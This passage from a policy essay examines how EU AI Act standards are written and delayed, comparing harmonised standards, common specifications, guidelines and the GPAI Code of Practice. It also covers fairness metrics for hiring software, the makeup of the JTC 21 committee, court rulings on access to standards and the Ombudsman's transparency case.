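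The delay may leave some people without the Act's protection for much longer than 16 months. Under a transitional rule, a type of high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. The later start date gives companies more time to release products that qualify for this exemption. Hiring software that changes often may lose the exemption quickly, but a stable system could keep it for years.

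This case is weak evidence that parliaments are generally quicker than standards committees, because changing a date is far easier than writing a test for robustness, and the approaching deadline of August 2026 put unusual pressure on everyone involved. Legislators would probably have taken longer than JTC 21 to write the technical details, and done it worse. But leaving the details to a committee doesn't make the whole system fast, because companies and regulators still have to wait for them.

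Besides changing dates, the amendment banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the preamble, the ban responds to developments in technology and society. It took effect on 2 December 2026, a little over a year after the Commission's proposal. A standards committee couldn't have imposed such a ban, however fast it worked, because its standards are voluntary.

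Legislators also found a way to keep part of the ban up to date without a standard. Systems that can produce such images but weren't designed to are banned unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate precautions. According to the preamble, precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. A precaution that was good enough in 2026 may therefore not be good enough in 2028, even if the law hasn't changed. But providers can't be sure in advance what a court will accept, and standards are meant to reduce that uncertainty.

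Supporters also argued that a law can stay the same if it specifies only results, and this half of their argument has held up better. The amendment left the basic requirements on logging, accuracy and human oversight in place. But the argument applies only to changes that fit the legislators' categories. The Commission's 2021 proposal was about systems with particular uses, so Parliament and the Council had to add separate rules for large models that people can use for almost anything.

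Laws can also change too quickly. When Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect, companies that had built risk management programmes for it lost the legal defence they had expected. In Europe, companies that had prepared for the August 2026 deadline saw their slower competitors get more time. If this happens often, companies will learn to put off preparing for new laws.

### Revising a finished standard

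Supporters could fairly reply that all these dates are for first editions, while their claim is about revising existing standards. Nobody has yet revised a standard cited under the AI Act, so the best evidence comes from SC 42.

The evidence on how quickly standards change isn't very encouraging. SC 42's specification on measuring classification performance appeared in 2022, and the full standard to replace it was still in development in July 2026. The committee is doing more than correcting mistakes, since the new version will also cover other tasks, including recommendation. SC 42's terminology standard is also from 2022. In October 2025, when companies were already selling AI agents, the committee was still planning a project to add the concepts needed for them.

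ISO and IEC normally review each standard at least every five years. A committee can start a revision earlier, but the new text still has to go through most of the same votes. Publication can take time even after everyone has agreed. ETUC's November 2025 newsletter describes a standard on transparency as ready to publish but held up by "important administrative delays".

The Commission must also cite a revised harmonised standard before it has legal effect, because each citation covers a particular edition. If JTC 21 published a better edition of EN 18286 in 2028, the presumption of conformity would stay with the 2026 edition until the Commission had assessed and cited the new one. In the meantime, a company could follow the better edition or the one with legal effect, and its lawyers would probably recommend the second. Europe's standards are in one sense easier to change than its laws,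 since Parliament needn't vote, but the standards body can't decide when a revision takes legal effect.

Some committees move quickly. China's security requirements for generative AI led to a national standard within two years. Fewer parties had to agree, and the state could settle disputes about what a model should refuse to write. Much of the delay in Europe comes from open enquiries and national votes, which distinguish a standard from a document issued by officials alone.

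### Common specifications and guidelines

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications without CEN and CENELEC. It must first have asked for standards, and the standards organisations must have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. The Commission must also have cited no suitable standard and not expect to cite one within a reasonable time. A provider that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard.

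The Commission could probably argue that these conditions are met for several subjects, but it told the European Ombudsman that it had no plans to use the power at that stage. The preamble to the 2026 amendment lists the lack of common specifications among the reasons for postponing the duties, although only the Commission can adopt them.

The Commission has good reasons to be reluctant to adopt common specifications. It would need to find experts who can write test methods, and many of them already sit on JTC 21. Announcing common specifications might also lead companies to withdraw their experts from the committee, since its work could soon be redundant. And once the Commission cites a standard on the same subject, it has to repeal the common specifications, so companies might have to adapt twice.

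Common specifications are also closer to prescriptive rules than harmonised standards are. A provider that doesn't follow them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, while a provider that doesn't follow a harmonised standard only has to show that its solution satisfies the law. The public might also have less influence, because national standards bodies wouldn't hold an enquiry and a vote, although the Commission has to consult an advisory forum and get the approval of a committee of EU governments.

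Guidelines are easier to produce. The Commission is preparing some in case the standards aren't ready by the 2027 deadline, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. The 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to publish guidelines by August 2027 on how the Act fits with other product laws. By September 2027, it must publish guidance on the plans providers need for monitoring systems after sale, including a template that providers don't have to use. Before the amendment, the Commission was supposed to make such a template compulsory.

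Guidelines are the most flexible of these documents because officials can revise them whenever they like, but they give providers very little legal protection. A national inspector will probably respect the Commission's reading of the Act, but a court doesn't have to, and following the guidelines creates no presumption of conformity. If the hiring company's logs match an example in the guidelines and an inspector still finds them inadequate, the company has a good argument but still has to prove that it complies.

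### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

For the large models behind chatbots, the EU has relied on a code of practice from the start. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025, less than a year after the AI Act entered into force. The code was about two months late, but it came out before the duties on these models began in August. By contrast, none of the standards for high-risk systems would have met their original date.

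The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but following it doesn't give providers a presumption of conformity. The 2026 amendment slightly weakened the Code's legal position by removing the Commission's power to approve codes through an implementing act. Legislators reasoned that a document with such limited legal effect didn't need formal approval. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't asked CEN and CENELEC for any standards on general-purpose models, so providers that want a presumption of conformity will have to wait years.

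The Code's wording also shows some of the drawbacks of speed. One commitment requires providers to assign responsibility within the company for systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The four kinds of responsibility are risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

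In October 2026, 15 months after the Code appeared, the European Commission published a report on what this one commitment means. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the text much as a court would interpret a statute, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a checklist. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification. A slower process might have produced a clearer text, though judging by the 1,288 comments on EN 18286, it might also have prolonged the debate. On balance, an imperfect code in 2025 was more useful than a better standard in 2028 would be, because these models were changing so quickly, although a company facing an inspection may disagree.

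### NIST drafts and technical specifications

NIST can publish guidance without asking any country to vote. It issued its profile for managing the risks of generative AI in July 2024. Two years later, SC 42's technical specification on the same subject was still in development, even though technical specifications are supposed to be a quick format.

NIST also writes "zero drafts", which are early texts on subjects such as the documentation of datasets. It collects public comments on each draft and offers the result to standards bodies as a starting point. This could shorten the time a working group spends on a first draft, but not the voting, and other countries may be wary of a text that began in a US government agency. NIST has also begun work on standards for AI agents, where an early start matters more because companies are building agents without any agreed way to test them.

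The weakness of NIST's documents is that one government controls them. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. A company in Canada or Brazil that had built its procedures around the framework had no say in this. International standards improve slowly, but a new government can't easily rewrite them.

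ISO's technical specifications are a compromise between a full standard and a government draft, because they skip the enquiry stage but countries still vote on them. SC 42 is working on several about subjects where practice is still changing, including red teaming, the reliability of AI systems and functional safety (whether a system stays safe when something goes wrong). But the Commission can't give one legal effect under the AI Act by citing it, because a harmonised standard has to be a European standard.

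| Document | Who decides | Presumption of conformity under the AI Act | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | National standards bodies, then the Commission | Yes, once cited | Speed |
| Common specifications | Commission and EU governments | Yes | Open drafting and national enquiries |
| Commission guidelines | Commission | No | Legal protection |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, then the Commission | No | Legal protection and some clarity |
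| NIST guidance | US government | No | Any vote by other countries |
| ISO technical specification | Countries on the committee | No | A wider vote |

The faster documents all either lack legal protection for the companies that follow them or leave out some of the people who would normally have a say. This is probably unavoidable, because a regulator will want to check a document carefully before letting companies use it to defend themselves to inspectors, and the people affected by it will want to be heard.

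### A plan to cut six years to four

On 6 October 2026, the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. It wants to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines for standards the Commission requests and clarify when it can use common specifications as a back-up. Other standards organisations could contribute, and the EU could make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system. Companies could use interim results to help show conformity before a standard is finished.

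Even if the reform had met its target, it wouldn't have helped much with AI. If the four years run from the Commission's request, a standard requested in May 2023 would be due in May 2027. EN 18286 was ready seven months before that, and the standards on risk management and cybersecurity may well arrive at about that time. All of them would meet or nearly meet the new target, yet all missed the date by which the AI Act's legislators needed them. For a subject like AI, legislators would do better to start the standards earlier, or to base the start date of the duties on a realistic estimate of how long the standards take.

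Relying on interim results could help more, because companies could start work before the final vote, but it is also risky. The wording of EN 18286 changed between the enquiry draft and the final version, so a company that had followed the draft closely would have had to check every clause again. The EU would need to decide whether an inspector can fault a company for following a draft that later turned out to be wrong.

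In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal. Its support is not surprising, since the proposal would give a larger role to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and many of the specifications behind the internet and open-source software come from such organisations.

Small companies are less satisfied. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission presented the reform as a way to save time and increase their representation. But on 3 December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other associations of small firms, supported the proposal's aims and called for stronger representation than it offers. Parliament and the Council can still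 change this before they agree on the text. Shorter deadlines would weaken small firms' representation further, because those that can't spare anyone for meetings often depend on the long enquiry period to learn what is in a draft.

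## Who has a say in standards, and who may read them?

Small firms at least have an association on JTC 21. Most people rejected by hiring software have never heard of the committee, although it is writing the standard for testing such software for bias. For many products, the absence of the people affected would hardly matter. The maker and the buyer of a plug both want it to fit the socket without giving anyone a shock, and an engineer can measure whether it does. Toy standards involve some judgment about how much risk to a child is acceptable, but almost everyone agrees that less toxic paint is better. Fairness is harder because people who understand the software equally well can disagree about what it should do.

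### Which kind of fairness?

Suppose the hiring software assesses 500 younger and 500 older applicants, and recruiters have judged twice as many of the younger ones suitable.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Suitable, according to recruiters | 200 | 100 |
| Suitable and recommended | 160 | 80 |
| Unsuitable but recommended | 30 | 40 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
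| Precision | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Share recommended | 38% | 24% |

The software recommends 80% of the suitable people and 10% of the unsuitable people in each group, so in that sense it treats both groups alike. But it recommends 24% of older people overall, compared with 38% of the other group. The ratio of these rates is 0.63, well below the 0.80 threshold of the American four-fifths rule.

Better engineering can't remove this conflict completely. When the groups differ in the share judged suitable, software that recommends even a few unsuitable people can't have the same recall, false positive rate and precision for both. To recommend 38% of each group, the software would have to pick 190 older applicants, at least 90 of whom the recruiters considered unsuitable. Whether that is right may depend on whether the recruiters undervalued older people. A committee that requires equal recall or equal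 rates of recommendation therefore helps decide who gets an interview.

Napolitano (2026) gives the example of Facebook's job adverts in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm delivered these adverts in a discriminatory way, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found a large gender gap in who saw the adverts. An advertiser might want its adverts to reach the people most likely to click on them, but a system that did this perfectly could still show mechanics' jobs almost entirely to men.

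Public bodies decided those cases. The AI Act leaves much of the definition of a suitable test for bias to a draft standard, JTC 21's prEN 18283. According to Napolitano, the draft opened for public comment in October 2026. If the comment period lasts the usual 12 weeks, it will run until at least late December.

### Should a committee answer such questions?

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the Act's real rule-making would probably happen in the standards bodies. Most companies will probably follow the standards, so these bodies' interpretation of the law is likely to become the normal one. The European Parliament can object to it but has no veto.

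Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), discuss how a committee can handle a question such as which kind of fairness to require. It can answer the question itself, but nobody elected its members, and the technical discussions tend to exclude the public. Or it can write down only what people already agree on. Laux and colleagues found that one major standards body has usually done this, and they warn that this approach leaves the hard questions to developers or users. For example, a standard might only tell a hiring company to choose a fairness measure and document the choice.

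Laux and colleagues prefer a third option, "ethical disclosure by default". The standard would specify minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to each use could make the choice. The hiring company would have to publish every figure in the table above, and an employer and its staff could decide which differences they accept. This is probably the best of the three for a horizontal standard, because people with different views of fairness can use the same figures. It helps applicants less, because they can't make the employer buy different software if they dislike the figures.

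The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests two ways to give public institutions more control. The Commission could write common specifications on safety and fundamental rights where harmonised standards fall short. A public benchmarking institute could address questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly, and add substantive standards to the committee's mostly procedural ones. Common specifications would make the Commission and EU governments responsible for the choice, but would not go through the national enquiries.

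The main defence of the present system is that the work needs people who build AI. A human rights lawyer may know how an unfair rejection harms an applicant, but not which records would reveal it or whether a proposed test is possible. The Commission adds that it is reasonable for private companies to take an active part because they are the main users of harmonised standards. These are good reasons to have engineers from the hiring company on the committee, but weaker reasons to let them choose between kinds of fairness, because knowing how to measure recall doesn't make anyone an authority on whether equal recall is enough.

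Even the choice of which groups to test is partly technical and partly about whose problems count, so it matters who sits on the standards committee.

### Two counts of JTC 21

No public list of JTC 21's experts exists. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 participants and reported in January 2025 that more than half came from companies or consultancies. Two months later, the committee's inclusiveness group sent the experts a questionnaire. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half.

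| | CEO's count | JTC 21's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Reported in January 2025 | Launched on 14 March 2025 |
| Method | Outsiders identified participants and their employers | The committee asked its experts about themselves |
| Sample | 143 people | Those who answered; the Commission gives no number |
| Companies | More than half, counting consultancies | Less than half, by implication |
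| Others | Academia 16%, civil society 9% | More than half, counting "independents" |

CEO's sample of 143 experts is large but incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. A bare majority of the sample is 72 people. If exactly 200 experts had registered and none of the other 57 worked for companies or consultancies, the corporate share would be 36%. If all 57 did, it would be about 65%. CEO's count therefore shows that companies and consultancies have a large presence, but it can't prove that they are a majority of the whole committee.

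The questionnaire was open to people whom CEO couldn't identify, but experts who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to answer it. The results are on an online platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how many people replied or how the questionnaire defined its categories.

The treatment of consultants could explain much of the difference. Suppose a committee of 100 has 40 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants and 45 people from universities, public authorities and civil society. CEO's method would put the corporate share at 55%. If the consultants described themselves as independent, the questionnaire would put the non-industry share at 60%. A consultant may be independent or may work mainly for one large AI company, so CEO wants consultants to name their clients.

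The Commission has been on both sides of this argument. In January 2025, it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", though it had no official figures. In February 2026, it cited the questionnaire in its defence, while saying in the same reply that it held no official statistics. Industry could be the largest single group under either count, because the questionnaire's majority combines four groups. CEO alleges that a few large companies dominate, but neither count shows this, since the corporate experts could come from many small firms.

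Headcount is also a poor measure of influence. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports around 200 registered participants at the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, but a few people who edit the text and attend every call can have more influence than dozens who come to the plenary. Employers can pay for that time more easily than charities can. The national committees that decide how each country votes also have influence, and neither count includes them.

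CEO also complained that JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office. The Commission replied that the national standards body hosting a plenary chooses the venue, and that the next one was at a university in Bath. Meeting in Microsoft's office is weak evidence that the company controls the standards, but it was a poor choice for a committee already facing suspicions about Big Tech.

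### Four organisations without a vote

EU law on standardisation provides for organisations that represent interests that might otherwise be overlooked. The four that receive EU support all follow JTC 21's work.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grants a year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
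| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness group |

The grants total about €4.2 million a year, but they have to cover standards on every subject, from toys to batteries. The Commission's own evaluation found that EU money offsets most of these organisations' costs, but that they still struggle with the time the work takes, the cost of taking part and a shortage of people who understand standardisation.

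The four can send experts and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote on a European standard. To affect a vote, they need allies in the national committees, and according to the same evaluation, they see patchy participation at national level as a handicap. ETUC might convince a working group in Brussels but still lose the votes of 20 countries where no union official follows AI standards.

Their work can still change a standard's text, and SBS's position in Working Group 2 is powerful because the group wrote EN 18286 and is writing the risk management standard. But taking part doesn't guarantee much influence. Under the enquiry draft of EN 18286, providers only "should consider" consulting workers, whereas a trade union confederation would presumably have preferred the mandatory "shall".

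Groups outside the four also take part, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. The EU also funds StandICT.eu, which gives grants to individual experts. The Commission says that work on AI standards has attracted far more experts on fundamental rights than other product safety work. That is probably true, but standards for machinery, for example, would be expected to attract fewer of these experts because they raise few questions about discrimination.

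### When a standard becomes part of the law

The argument about who writes standards became more serious in 2016 because of a court case over crushed stone. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin with stone from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, and the builder blamed pyrite, a mineral in the stone that can swell. A harmonised European standard covered this kind of stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret the standard, which a private organisation had written.

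The Court of Justice answered that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. A private body writes the text, but the Commission requests it, monitors the work and publishes the reference, and the standard then has legal effects. The judges also held that the presumption of conformity did not settle whether the stone was good enough under the contract of sale. By the same reasoning, an employer could argue that hiring software was not what it had paid for, even if the software met a cited standard.

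After *James Elliott*, the Commission tightened its checks on standards and moved citations to the legislation series of the Official Journal. The ruling also made it harder to defend charging people to read standards, since they are part of the same body of law as Parliament's laws, which are free to read online.

### Paying to read a standard

Standards bodies sell their documents. ISO charges roughly 200 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001, and national bodies set their own prices for European standards, so the same text can cost several times more in one country than in another. Even ten documents would cost the hiring company little compared with testing its software. The price is a much bigger obstacle for a rejected applicant, a journalist or a charity that wants to check one clause.

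Standards bodies have a reasonable argument for charging readers. Sales help pay for secretariats, meetings and editing, while employers usually pay for the experts' time. If standards were free to read, governments or participants would have to pay more. Higher fees for participants would make the committees even less open to people without a corporate employer.

The leading case on access began in 2018, when two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org from the United States and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three dealt with toy safety, including chemistry sets, and one with nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

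In March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It reasoned that the standards form part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law requires, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Without access to the toy standard, for example, a parent can't check whether a manufacturer followed it. The judges did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards.

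The Commission accepts that it has to disclose standards that form part of EU law. EN 18286 became one of them on 14 October 2026, so anyone who lives in the EU can now ask the Commission for a copy and should normally get an answer within 15 working days. People who get a copy this way might not be free to republish it. The ruling also doesn't cover documents that the EU has not cited, such as ISO/IEC 42001, even if a company needs them to understand a standard that the EU has cited.

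In late 2024, the international bodies ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the General Court over its decision to release European standards based on their texts. The dispute matters for AI because Europe adopts some of SC 42's documents word for word, as it did with the terminology standard. If ISO and IEC expected citation to reduce their sales, they would have a reason to resist European adoption of their texts, and companies could end up with more separate standards to follow.

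### Are drafts and minutes covered too?

Free access to a cited standard comes too late for anyone who wants to change it. Before citation, outsiders can normally see a draft only during the public enquiry. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents stay inside the organisations that cooperate on them. Anyone who wants more detail has to approach a national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) advises. When experts use information from outside the official minutes, the code of conduct also forbids them to reveal other participants' identities or employers without those participants' consent.

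The Commission argues that neither court ruling applies to this material. A draft gives nobody a presumption of conformity, so it has no legal effect and isn't part of EU law. The same goes for agendas, minutes and experts' contributions. The Commission also believes that releasing any of these documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and that it must therefore refuse requests for them.

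The first half of this argument is sound as far as it goes, since both rulings were about finished standards. The second half is less convincing. A free draft might well reduce the standards bodies' sales, because it may closely resemble the final text, but free minutes wouldn't, because nobody buys them. Secrecy has other benefits. Engineers may speak more openly about their products' faults if competitors and journalists can't quote them, and a company might not send anyone to a meeting with public minutes. But the committee could still protect these discussions if it published short minutes that recorded the options and the reasons for its choice, without saying who said what.

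Parliament's committees also do some of their bargaining in private, but voters know who the members of Parliament are and can remove them. A person who thinks that prEN 18283 uses the wrong kind of fairness can't find out which companies argued for it.

### The Ombudsman's case

In May 2025, CEO asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. On 16 July, before it had an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration by EU institutions. CEO wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, give access to the minutes and working documents, and apply rules on balanced membership and conflicts of interest like those for its own expert groups.

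The Commission turned down the request for documents in August, saying that it didn't hold them. That is a narrow answer, because five officials from the unit that supervises the AI Act can log in to CEN-CENELEC's platform, where the minutes are kept. The platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. CEO could have asked the Commission to reconsider but didn't.

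European Ombudsman Anjinho opened case 1974/2025 on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of experts and their employers. She wrote that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC would have to address "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. She also challenged the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what these bodies produce or how they produce it. That statement seemed hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, where the Court of Justice relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the work.

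In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting, but said that the technical content belongs to the standards bodies. It pointed to its observers in JTC 21, its review of the drafts, its grants to civil society and the right of governments and Parliament to object. It rejected CEO's idea of copying the rules for expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Any company that sells AI has an interest in AI standards, so the rule would shut out the people who know most about the technology.

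This is a strong objection to banning conflicts of interest, but it doesn't apply to publishing them. An engineer from the hiring company could stay on the committee if her employer were listed publicly beside her name. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. It had earlier cited data protection too. That is a better reason, but the committee could address it by publishing how many experts each organisation sends, without their names.

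On 30 April, Anjinho wrote again in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She welcomed the detailed reply but pointed out that the Court of Justice had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. An overriding public interest may therefore still justify releasing them, and only a court can settle the question. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss the Commission's legal means of demanding more openness.

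Anjinho closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, and announced the outcome two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. But Anjinho also stressed that the procedures for writing such important documents should be transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

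CEO lost on maladministration but won some support for its main complaint. The Ombudsman's suggestions don't bind the Commission, which can't simply order private organisations to publish their minutes. But the Commission has some leverage because it writes the requests for standards, pays for part of the work and decides what to cite. It could, for instance, make a public breakdown of experts' employers a condition of its next request.

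In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation, which includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. Adach lists access to harmonised standards and uncertainty about their legal status among the problems behind the proposal. Parliament and the Council are unlikely to agree on it in time to affect the first AI standards. CEN and CENELEC could publish a breakdown of JTC 21's members by employer without waiting for a new law, which would settle most of the argument about who sits on the committee.
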